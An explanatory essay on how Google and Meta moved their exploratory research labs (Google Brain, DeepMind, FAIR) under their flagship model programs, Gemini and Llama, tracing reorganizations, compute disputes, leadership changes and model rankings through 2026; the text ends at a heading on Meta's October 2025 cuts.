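# How large AI firms folded exploratory research groups into flagship model programs, and what it did to research

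## How research labs inside AI firms worked before 2023

In the decade before 2023, a few large technology firms ran laboratories where scientists studied artificial intelligence much as they might have at a university, but with better pay and more computers. Google had two, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Facebook, now Meta, founded Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013 and later renamed it Fundamental AI Research. Many scientists in these labs did exploratory research, in which researchers largely choose their own problems and don't know at the start what use the work will be to a product.

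Since 2023, both firms have moved their labs under the leadership, budget and goals of a flagship model program, the effort to train, improve and ship a firm's main general-purpose model, such as Gemini at Google. This can affect which problems people study, what they may publish and whether they stay. It can also affect who gets compute, the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to run experiments and to train and serve models. To judge these effects, readers need to know how the labs worked before, including what worked badly.

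### Why firms paid for research they might never sell

Companies have an obvious reason to fund research into better ways of training models, which lower computing costs. It is harder to explain why they would also pay people to study subjects such as the machine learning of smell. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) was drafted in December 2022 by a Brain researcher who worked on smell, and published after Google had laid the researcher off. It estimates that Brain and similar labs paid hundreds of people roughly ten times academic salaries to do pure research.

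Firms funded these labs partly to help with recruitment and reputation. A firm that needs several thousand machine learning engineers can gain from employing a handful of famous scientists, because their names attract applicants. The former Brain researcher had never thought of applying to Apple, which had no visible presence in the field. The researcher also suspected that the smell team was partly meant to bring prestige.

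Open-ended research also occasionally produced large successes. Brain's work gave Google TensorFlow (software for building machine learning models) and much better machine translation, and contributed to the firm's own AI chips, called tensor-processing units or TPUs. Nobody could have predicted which projects would succeed, so the firm in effect funded many at low cost, any of which might lead to a product. This also kept experts at the firm who could respond quickly to discoveries made elsewhere, although, according to the essay, experts may well leave once the firm cancels the projects they came for.

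Google had reason to publish its results because it could put a better language system in front of a billion users. It stood to gain from progress in language processing whoever made it, and publishing drew outsiders to the problem. This reasoning holds only while the publishing firm gains more from the field's growth than its competitors do, so much of the case for open-ended research at Google depended on the firm being comfortably in the lead. The essay is one former employee's reconstruction, not a record of what executives decided, but it helps explain why the arrangement came under strain so quickly once that lead was in doubt.

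### Exploration and exploitation

Firms struggled to sustain exploratory research long before AI. The standard explanation comes from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, by the organization theorist James March (1991). An organization needs both exploration (search, experimentation, risk taking, play and discovery) and exploitation (refinement, production, efficiency and execution), but the two compete for the same resources.

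March argues that exploitation has an advantage over exploration. Its returns come quickly and are easy to trace to their cause, while returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often turn up far from the people who did the work. An organization that learns from experience therefore learns to exploit. As it gets better at a familiar activity, the reward for repeating that activity grows, and unfamiliar activities look worse by comparison, even ones that would be better in the long run. Exploration can shrink this way without any executive deciding to cut it. An organization that only explores also fails, because it has, in March's words, "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence."

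March's paper illustrates this with a small simulation. Reality is represented by 30 statements, each true or false. Fifty people hold beliefs about them, and the organization has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts out blank. In each period, people who differ from the code on a statement adopt its position with a fixed probability, and the code shifts toward the majority view among people whose beliefs match reality better than it does. Eventually everyone agrees, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. Across repeated runs, the final level of knowledge was highest when the code changed quickly and people adopted it slowly, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it. When March mixed slow and fast adopters, the slow ones produced a disproportionate share of the gains but the fast ones benefited more from them, so individuals have no obvious reason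 to be slow.

The model gives a reason to shelter some people from the official view of what matters. It leaves out budgets, chips and customers, so nobody can use it to work out how much exploration an AI firm needs. March's term is also broader than exploratory research. A team that tries hundreds of variations on Gemini is exploring in March's sense, but it isn't doing exploratory research, because somebody else chose the problem.

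### Google Brain

Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in 2011 (Fortune, 2024). Of the three labs, it gave individual researchers the most freedom. Dean wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (2017) that its researchers "set their own agendas", and a Google recruiting page added that they decided how closely to work with products. The stated reason was that many advances might take years to become useful. Both sources promote Google, but former staff remembered the lab in much the same way. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, describes Brain as a lab where people pursued passion projects with minimal supervision.

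Publications were the main output and, to a fair degree, the measure of success. One 2017 conference accepted 23 of the team's papers, at about twice the usual acceptance rate, and a third of the team's papers that year had co-authors from other institutions. For some time, Google tied researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company, according to Modern Descartes.

Google Brain allocated compute through an internal market. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, a former researcher there, told The Star that people pooled their credits and borrowed from teammates who were asleep or on vacation. She remembered this as a way of bonding.

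The transformer came out of this setting. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it in 2017 as a new neural network design for handling text. The paper had eight authors at Google Brain and Google Research, the division to which Brain belonged. For each word, a transformer computes how much weight to give every other word in the passage. During training it does this for all the words at once, while earlier designs went through them in order. It therefore makes good use of chips that perform many calculations in parallel, and engineers can train it on far more text. The researchers tested it on translation, a task close to Google's business. They had not set out to build a chatbot, the application that later made the transformer famous.

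### DeepMind

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It ran largely independently of Google until shortly before the merger, according to Smith's *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (2023). Internally, it was the more top-down of Google's two labs. *A Peek at the DeepMind Research Process* (ArnoldIT, 2017), a digest of press reporting, says that researchers gave progress updates every two months and team leaders moved resources accordingly. The lab formed temporary "strike teams" for some goals.

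One such team built AlphaGo, the program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and improved by playing against itself. Google had no Go product to sell. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, told The Star that the team had ample compute. The leadership concentrated people and chips on one target, much as a flagship model program does, but the lab had picked this target itself, and it was a scientific one.

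Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded DeepMind's research. Demis Hassabis wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019) that DeepMind's mission needed "pioneering research on many fronts over many years". Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reported that DeepMind lost £476.6 million in 2019, despite revenue of £265.5 million, largely for research and development done for its owner. A Google unit then waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan.

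### FAIR

Facebook was late to set up a research lab. According to *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018), the company worked on engineering projects with deadlines of six months or less before it created FAIR, its AI research lab. Its technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, refused to create a research lab for five years, then decided in 2013 that AI had become too important to go without one. Meta recalled on the lab's tenth anniversary that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, went to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, to recruit.

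Yann LeCun, whom Facebook chose to lead FAIR, told The Next Web (2020) that he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" in organizing the lab. FAIR published almost all of its work and released most of its code. Facebook promised researchers control of their own agenda, let many of them split their time with a university, and gave some universities money and hardware (Facebook, 2018). Other groups were mostly responsible for shipping features, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*. That separation was never complete, and by the lab's fifth anniversary Facebook had put FAIR inside a larger AI organization that also did applied work.

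FAIR used its freedom for research that takes years to judge, such as its work on self-supervised vision. Image-recognition systems of the time mostly learned from pictures that people had labeled by hand. A self-supervised system learns from unlabeled pictures, for instance by predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest. LeCun hoped that machines could eventually learn how the world behaves by watching it. Facebook (2020) expected the approach to matter for the next generation of AI, and Meta's *Yann LeCun* page lists new papers on it from 2022 and 2023.

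### What the freedom cost

By the early 2020s, Google was paying several teams to do the same work. Brain had a project on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of it. Other teams in Brain and Google Research were building models that also handled images. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and its own model that handled both images and text, Flamingo. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Dean described writing a one-page memo in which he called it stupid to split chips and people this way. The teams "weren't really collaborating", Dean said in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. An eight-hour time difference made collaboration harder, as did politics, since DeepMind's executives had spent years seeking more autonomy from Google.

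The credit market made matters worse for researchers whose ideas needed a lot of compute. David Luan, who had run engineering at OpenAI, later led Google's language model effort for about a year. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan said that a researcher who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. So the pooling that Goldie remembered fondly worked for a handful of friends but broke down at the scale of a large language model. OpenAI, a much smaller company, used Google's transformer to build GPT-3, the 2020 model that could write passable prose on almost any subject. Luan has an interest in saying that OpenAI won through focus, but Dean, who had reason to defend Brain, somewhat agreed when the interviewers put that account to him.

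DeepMind had no such difficulty concentrating its resources, but it did not build GPT-3 either. In Root Nodes' *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former employee blames the lab's preference for papers in elite journals and for problems it could clearly show it had solved, like Go. Language modeling has no point at which it is solved, and in 2019 nobody knew whether a bigger model would be worth the expense. If both accounts are right, Google's labs missed the same project for nearly opposite reasons, and central direction alone would not have been enough.

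Google had a working chatbot, Meena, before ChatGPT existed, and employees chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. Jeff Dean told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google had judged such systems by the standards of a search engine, and by those standards they made far too many mistakes. They could also be offensive. Google failed to see how useful people would find them for tasks outside search, such as drafting a note to a vet. In this case the company lacked product judgment rather than research, and merging labs does not obviously correct that.

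### ChatGPT and the single large model

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity showed that the research behind it was useful. In March's terms, that line of research suddenly had returns that were near, large and obvious, while the returns on other research did not change. The reasons for publishing freely weakened at the same time, because OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft gave it the means to reach as many users as Google could.

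The growing scale of the work also mattered. Oriol Vinyals, later one of Gemini's leaders, recalled in The Transcript Desk's interview an early Brain project that trained 50 models on 300 million images. When it ran out of processors, Dean changed a number on an internal website and the capacity doubled. Nobody could double capacity that way for a frontier training run, the long computation that produces a model at the limit of what is currently possible. Such a run ties up a great many chips at once. Two labs with half the chips each must either settle for half the computation or take twice as long, and each needs its own specialists in data and infrastructure. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and was another of Gemini's leaders, thought one unified team was much better than five small ones. Vinyals added that a single strong model could surpass many of the separate models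 already used in Google's products.

In April 2023, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, promising faster progress from "one focused team" (Alba and Love, 2023). Dean later told Fortune that the merger let Google "pool the compute" for one large effort.

This argument against training several rival language models in one company is hard to fault, even though the people making it ran the resulting program. But it does not apply to all of the labs' other work. The smell project, for example, duplicated nothing at DeepMind, and its chips would have made little difference to Gemini. Whether such research survives a merger depends on how the firm uses the people and compute that its main model does not strictly need.

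## Google: merging two labs and tying them to Gemini

Pichai kept changing who controlled Google DeepMind after creating it. Through 2024, the changes mostly brought more people, chips and products into the unit, which gave Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, more power. From 2025, authority over Gemini moved to Hassabis's deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. In August 2026, Hassabis stopped running the unit.

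### April 2023: one chief executive for two labs

Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gained the most from the merger. Pichai put him in charge of building Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems", according to *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis's published note to staff. This research was supposed to power the company's next products.

Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and reported to Pichai rather than to Hassabis. He also took charge of the company's most important technical AI projects, beginning with the series of models that became Gemini, which could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

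In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) said a new Scientific Board, led by Kavukcuoglu, would oversee the direction of research and draw members from across the merged groups. Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind in 2012 and started its deep learning team. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, now reported to him. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice president of product. Having a product executive near the top was a change for Brain's researchers, who had largely set their own agendas. Hassabis did not specify whether the board could stop a project or decide who got compute.

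The rest of Google Research remained separate under James Manyika and kept algorithms and theory, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. So a good deal of Google's exploratory research stayed outside the unit that was about to build Gemini.

Both executives gave speed as the main reason for merging, and Hassabis also wanted simpler decisions. Alba and Love described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. In a 2026 interview reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Hassabis said that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects, and that it was "getting complicated having two groups, especially given the amount of compute needed". He said this while Gemini was doing well and he was still in charge of the lab that made it, but his account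 fits Dean's memo about splitting chips.

### 2024: Google DeepMind takes in more models and an app

After the merger, some teams that built AI models were still in Google Research. Pichai moved them to Google DeepMind in April 2024. His memo *Building for our AI future* explains that Google wanted to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place" and give its product divisions a single place to go for models. The move also put the expensive computing power for training these models under one part of the company (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), so Hassabis gained chips as well as staff.

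The merger left Google Research with a narrower job. Pichai assigned it computing systems, the foundations of machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society. These fields are still broad, and they include quantum computing, which people expect to take years to judge a success or a failure. But a Google Research scientist whose idea required building a large model would now presumably have to take it to the unit responsible for Gemini.

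Pichai also moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, only a year after he had decided to keep responsible AI in Google Research. The stated purpose was to bring the teams closer to where the company built its models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group, which was investing more in testing.

In October 2024, Pichai moved the Gemini app team from the division that ran search and advertising to Hassabis's group (Pichai, 2024, *The AI opportunity*). He expected the move to get new models into the app faster, improve feedback between the two teams, and make post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training run) more efficient. In April 2025, Josh Woodward, who headed Google's experimental products group, took over the app.

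DeepMind seemed to gain power within Google rather than lose it to headquarters. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* reports that Hassabis demanded more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generation in 2024, and got it. By the end of that year, he ran most of Google's model building from London. In exchange, DeepMind, which had once chosen a board game as its main project, became responsible for an app that had to compete with ChatGPT.

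### 2025: Kavukcuoglu gets a second boss

In June 2025 Pichai created the post of chief AI architect for Kavukcuoglu, who moved from London to Mountain View. *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a memo saying that Kavukcuoglu would "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products". He reported directly to Pichai in this job. He also remained Google DeepMind's chief technology officer and reported to Hassabis in that role, according to *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (Reuters, 2025).

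Formally, the appointment gave Kavukcuoglu authority over putting Gemini into products and did not change who controlled research. But his influence seems to have gone further. For *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Four said some leaders at the lab lost influence in the months after the appointment, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction. Five said he had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026. Two thought Hassabis had begun handing Gemini to deputies shortly after starting it in 2023.

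These sources were anonymous, but Hassabis later said something similar in public. In his August 2026 message to staff, he described Gemini as being in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Hassabis had a reason to stress continuity at that moment, but Kavukcuoglu probably controlled Gemini in practice well before his title reflected it.

### 2026: Brin's push and the August reshuffle

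Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, no longer held an executive title in 2026 but still had a lot of influence over the company's AI work. Two people familiar with his remarks told Cai that he had urged key AI staff to go all in on Gemini. In April, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall and pressed the lab to move faster.

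According to one of Cai's sources, Brin also used his standing to steer resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. If the account is right, researchers were under pressure from someone outside their reporting lines. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's involvement.

On August 5, Pichai announced the unit's largest leadership change since the merger. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He gained formal authority over Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions.

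Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) felt close, and that he wanted to give up daily management to concentrate on the big picture. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate and "stay focused on the AI frontier".

Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's two original technical leads, left at the same time to start a company. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Google said Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected. It did not attribute the leadership change to model delays.

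People close to the lab suspected that Hassabis stepped back because Kavukcuoglu had outmaneuvered him in a falling-out, according to a Bloomberg columnist's report relayed by The Next Web. Google has not addressed this, and there is little public evidence for it. The more ordinary explanation, that Hassabis had been gradually withdrawing from daily management for a year, fits earlier accounts of who was running Gemini.

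### Did the lab lose its independence?

On August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that day-to-day work would remain the same. They also said several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three engineers at the lab said power was shifting to Mountain View. They thought the lab had lost some of its independence because Hassabis was no longer chief executive and had no successor. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

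The published messages support some of the engineers' account. Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive, and one person now answers to Pichai for Gemini, its app and frontier research. Hassabis also approvingly called the unit the "AI engine room of Google", so the engineers were right that the rest of the company had come to depend on it. But neither message mentions moving nontechnical teams or explains how much freedom researchers have to choose their problems.

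Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini. This suggests that their freedom depended on particular managers rather than on a rule or a protected budget. If so, it could disappear without anyone announcing a policy against exploratory research. Google did not immediately share plans for those teams or their projects, which makes its promise of autonomy harder to assess.

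Hassabis's departure from daily management may matter for the same reason. Under him, Google DeepMind pursued a wider range of projects than its rivals, and according to Reuters he had at times worked against efforts that might have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business or cared too much about long-term science. Kavukcuoglu had a reputation at Google for being more attuned to commercial needs.

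Kavukcuoglu still spoke for the program in late 2026. He appeared at a conference in September as head of the unit, and on November 18 he announced Google's latest flagship model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

### Gemini against its rivals

Outsiders can partly check Pichai's promise of faster progress by comparing Gemini with other companies' models.

The best evidence in favor of the merger is Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, 31 months after combining the labs. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, told Nolan that it was briefly the smartest model in the world. OpenAI responded by declaring a "code red", the same term Google had used after ChatGPT came out.

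Google soon lost its lead. By June 2026, its top models often fell outside the top five on public leaderboards, as Fortune (2026) noted. In May, Google had announced a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised it for June, but Google missed that date and another in mid-July. Engineers refreshed the model's training data in late June, but the results disappointed them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*.

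Google meanwhile kept releasing Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper, but never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September the best Flash model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests.

Coding was the main weakness. One engineer told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Rivals were meanwhile making their models better at writing software and carrying out long tasks. Two of Cai's sources blamed a shortage of compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left coding with too few resources. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that low morale also contributed to the delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026).

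The merger should have reduced some of these problems. Hassabis had wanted simpler decisions, but three years later Gemini's leaders were still arguing over resources. Teams in Google Cloud, Android and consumer products also helped develop AI, which made coordination harder than at a smaller company.

After the labs combined, Google DeepMind still had to compete for chips, now with Google Cloud, which sells computing power to outside customers. One of Cai's sources said that when Kavukcuoglu took over, senior people in the cloud division expected disputes over chips to ease. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, concluded that the cloud division had won and that Gemini 3 Pro had been "the peak".

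That verdict held only until September 30, when Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, initially for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and scored 23 points more than Google's previous model above the Flash class. On one test of agents that use a computer's command line, the score rose 53 percentage points to 57%.

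Employees disagreed about how much these scores meant. Anonymous staff told Bloomberg that the model struggled with some coding tasks in real work, but Google called such claims inaccurate. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, some employees thought Google had caught up, and others expected Gemini 4 to trail in certain areas even at its best. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, points out that companies can train models to do well on benchmarks. The complaints could therefore be accurate despite the high scores.

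Google then released improved versions quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that the model took first place on a revised version of the index on October 28, though only selected users could try it. Gemini 4 Carbon also came second among coding agents, an area where Google had usually done poorly.

Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, and this time the public could use it immediately. Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon but ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It performed about as well as Anthropic's best models in coding, at a much lower cost per task.

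### Why the rankings cannot settle whether merging helped

Nobody knows how Google would have done with two labs. The merged unit did well compared with Google in 2022, when the company had the research but no product to compete with ChatGPT. But Google made other changes in those years. It moved more teams into the unit in 2024, Brin returned to work on AI, and the company bought more chips. By 2026 it expected to spend up to $205 billion in a single year on buildings and equipment. Google might have needed the merger to build Gemini 3, or it might mostly have needed money and urgency.

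The slump of 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Supporters of consolidation can argue that rivals overtook Google because it had not consolidated enough. Its lab still pursued more projects than theirs did, and its leaders still disagreed. Brin's position is close to this. Critics can reply that Google had put its best people into one race, given them the wrong priorities and worn them out. One engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Both explanations fit the missed dates, so we cannot use the dates to decide between them.

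The neglect of coding raises a more specific worry about relying on one program. If its leaders overlook something important, the firm may have no other group with enough people and compute to pursue it. A separate Google Brain might have bet on coding in 2025. But Brain and DeepMind were separate when both failed to build GPT-3, so keeping a second lab doesn't guarantee that a firm will pursue the right work. The quick improvement in coding during 2026 also suggests that the leaders of a single large program can correct a mistake fairly fast once they recognize it.

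We also can't learn much about the August reshuffle from Gemini 4, because much of the work must have been done under the earlier arrangement. Google introduced Argon eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu formally took over, and Hassabis had already praised the progress on Gemini 4 in his parting message. By most accounts, though, Kavukcuoglu was already running the work before he formally took over.

The ranking can also change a lot within weeks. Carbon was first in late October, but by mid-November a slightly better Google model was third because Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models. Evaluations of the merger ending in November 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 would each have reached a different conclusion.

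And the index measures only finished models. If Google closed the projects that Dean's and Vinyals's former staff had been free to pursue, Gemini's score would not fall. It might rise for a while as the people and chips from those projects moved to the main model.

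## Meta: how FAIR was placed below product and superintelligence teams

Google put the head of a research lab in charge of its flagship model, whereas Meta moved its main model, Llama, from FAIR, the research lab that built the first version, to a product group. FAIR kept its name, but Mark Zuckerberg gave authority over the model, and the most expensive new researchers, to other teams. By August 2025, FAIR was one of four teams in a division run by an outsider, and its official job was to supply ideas to the team that trained the models.

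### How FAIR built Llama and lost it

FAIR moved under a product division before Meta had a flagship model program. According to *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025), the company folded the lab into Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, in 2022, and many researchers left. ChatGPT was not yet out, so competition with OpenAI cannot explain that move.

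The lab then helped Meta respond to ChatGPT. In February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release, it published Llama, a large language model that outsiders could obtain for free, and in July it released Llama 2. This quick response fits the former Brain researcher's argument that firms keep open-ended labs partly to have experts on hand when a discovery made elsewhere turns out to matter.

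Despite Llama's success, more than half of the 14 researchers who wrote its paper had left Meta six months after publishing it. The Information reported at the time that many had left after a fight over compute with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. Like Google, Meta had the problem of two research groups building competing language models, and it began before any product manager took over.

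Meta had also set up a separate generative AI product group, GenAI, under Ahmad Al-Dahle. After Llama 2, a GenAI team took over the model, and FAIR had little role in it. In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and GenAI into a single group, a change that a former FAIR leader described to Goldman as a "blow". The two kept their own names and managers, and Meta said the arrangement improved coordination and sped up decisions.

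Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that losing Llama was good for the lab. With GenAI responsible for products, FAIR could return to long-term research on machines that understand the physical world, reason and plan. LeCun doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, so from his point of view Llama was a distraction. But this arrangement leaves a lab dependent on executives who have no immediate use for its work, whereas Zuckerberg had a pressing reason to fund FAIR while it made Llama.

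One former FAIR researcher, who was not worried about this, told Goldman that the industry was in a phase of exploitation and that "exploration will come back very soon", which was why companies kept such teams. Exploitation and exploration are March's terms, but his argument gives no reason to expect exploration to come back on its own.

### What former staff inferred

Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees in April 2025. Many of them said FAIR had been withering for years and Meta had steadily moved resources from open-ended research to products. They also said the lab got less compute than the generative AI teams. Meta declined to comment on how it divided compute.

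A researcher who left in 2021 recalled that people at FAIR could pitch a project in robotics or speech recognition to a manager "and just do it", which is good evidence of how the lab used to work. Another, who left in 2023, thought that Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR at this point". Both left before the January 2024 regrouping, so neither saw its effects from inside. But LeCun and the company had obvious reasons to deny that the lab was in decline. Nobody disputed that GenAI had taken over Llama, and an outsider could guess at Zuckerberg's priorities from that alone.

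Some former employees accepted or welcomed the shift toward products. Erik Meijer, whose team at Meta lost its jobs in 2022, thought it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He wanted industrial labs to work closely with product teams, and companies to fund fundamental research through unrestricted grants to universities. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, considered the shift natural. But he also described the old FAIR as a place where people could do a professor's work "with a lot more compute", and the grants Meijer proposed would have to be very large to replace that.

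### Llama 4 and the case for starting again

After Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, researchers complained that the company had rushed it and had said too little about how it worked. They also suspected that its test results were inflated. An experimental version briefly came second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Buntz (2025) recounts in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* that this version gave unusually long answers full of emojis and differed from the one the public could download. Meta confirmed that it had customized that version for chat but denied having trained Llama 4 on test questions.

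By late October, the public Llama 4 models ranked in the 80s and 90s for general text on the same site. That ranking exaggerates the failure, because it was taken after six months and any model slips as newer ones arrive. But the Llama 4 models had trailed from the beginning, and Chinese models that were also free to download ranked above them.

On a podcast in October 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama ..." (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026). Shortly after Llama 4's release, he called Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which labels data for training models. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. It recommended a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg had come to believe in very small teams, and he wanted "the smallest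 group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head" (SiliconANGLE, *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit*, 2025).

Meta had good reasons to want a change. Its research teams had fought over compute in 2023, and two years and several reorganizations later, people familiar with the company told CNBC that FAIR and the product teams were still competing for it. Executives considered the organization slow and bureaucratic. Meta's main model had disappointed, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept improving theirs.

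However, GenAI had made Llama 4, not FAIR. The model's failure was a strong reason to replace the people in charge of Llama, but a weak reason to shrink a lab that had been sidelined for more than a year. It doesn't prove that Meta was wrong to give the model to a product group, since FAIR had lost much of the original Llama team by the autumn of 2023 and might have done no better. The complaints about duplication and slow decisions are more relevant to FAIR than the complaints about Llama 4.

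### A new division above the lab

Joelle Pineau, who had directed FAIR since 2023, announced her resignation four days before Llama 4 came out. She wrote that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. Some former colleagues saw her exit as a sign that the lab was finished. Pineau said that support for exploratory research at Meta remained strong and that the timing was right for her personally.

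LeCun ran the lab temporarily while Meta looked for a successor. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, took part in the search, which suggests how much FAIR already depended on the product side of the company. Meta chose Rob Fergus, a research director at Google DeepMind. TechCrunch's *Meta taps former Google DeepMind director to lead its AI research lab* describes the appointment as an attempt to revive a lab that had lost many researchers, some to startups and some to GenAI. Fergus had worked at Meta as a research scientist before spending five years at Google's labs, according to AIChief's *Meta Recruits Former DeepMind Director Robert Fergus to Head FAIR* (2025).

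In late May, Cox divided Meta's other AI staff into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took charge of Llama. The reorganization cut no jobs. Cox hoped that smaller teams with fewer dependencies on one another would ship faster. FAIR stayed outside this structure but gave up a multimedia team, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported.

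Cox's plan lasted about five weeks. On June 30 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put all the company's AI teams into it, including FAIR, along with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer as part of a deal in which Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) pointed out that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's researchers might not welcome the choice. Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

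In August Wang split the division into four teams. He led the first, TBD Lab, a small group that trains Meta's largest models. Fergus led the second, FAIR, with LeCun as its chief scientist. Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software company GitHub, ran the third, which worked on products and applied research. The fourth managed chips and data centers. LeCun had once had a nearly free hand in organizing the lab. He and Fergus now reported to Wang, who was in his twenties and had never been a researcher.

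Wang also gave FAIR a new purpose. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again* (Glover, 2025) reports that his memo called the lab an "innovation engine" that would feed its research into TBD Lab's training runs. Until then, FAIR had worked more like an academic department. It may have continued to choose its own problems while supplying TBD Lab, but its managers could now easily judge whether a project was useful by asking whether TBD Lab wanted the results. Much of FAIR's work in its first decade would have failed that test at the start.

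Wang dissolved AGI Foundations and sent its members to the product team, the infrastructure team and FAIR. The memo did not list TBD Lab as a destination. Meta evidently wanted new people to build the new model, and FAIR became one of the places it sent people it did not need for that work.

Glover counted this as Meta's fourth AI overhaul in less than six months. Wang conceded that such changes could be disruptive, but thought the right structure would bring "more velocity over the long term". The disruption probably hurt FAIR more than it hurt a product team, because a researcher whose project will take years needs a manager who remembers why it began. Within one summer, FAIR's researchers had been led by Pineau, LeCun and Fergus in turn, and then placed under Wang.

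### The October 2025 cuts

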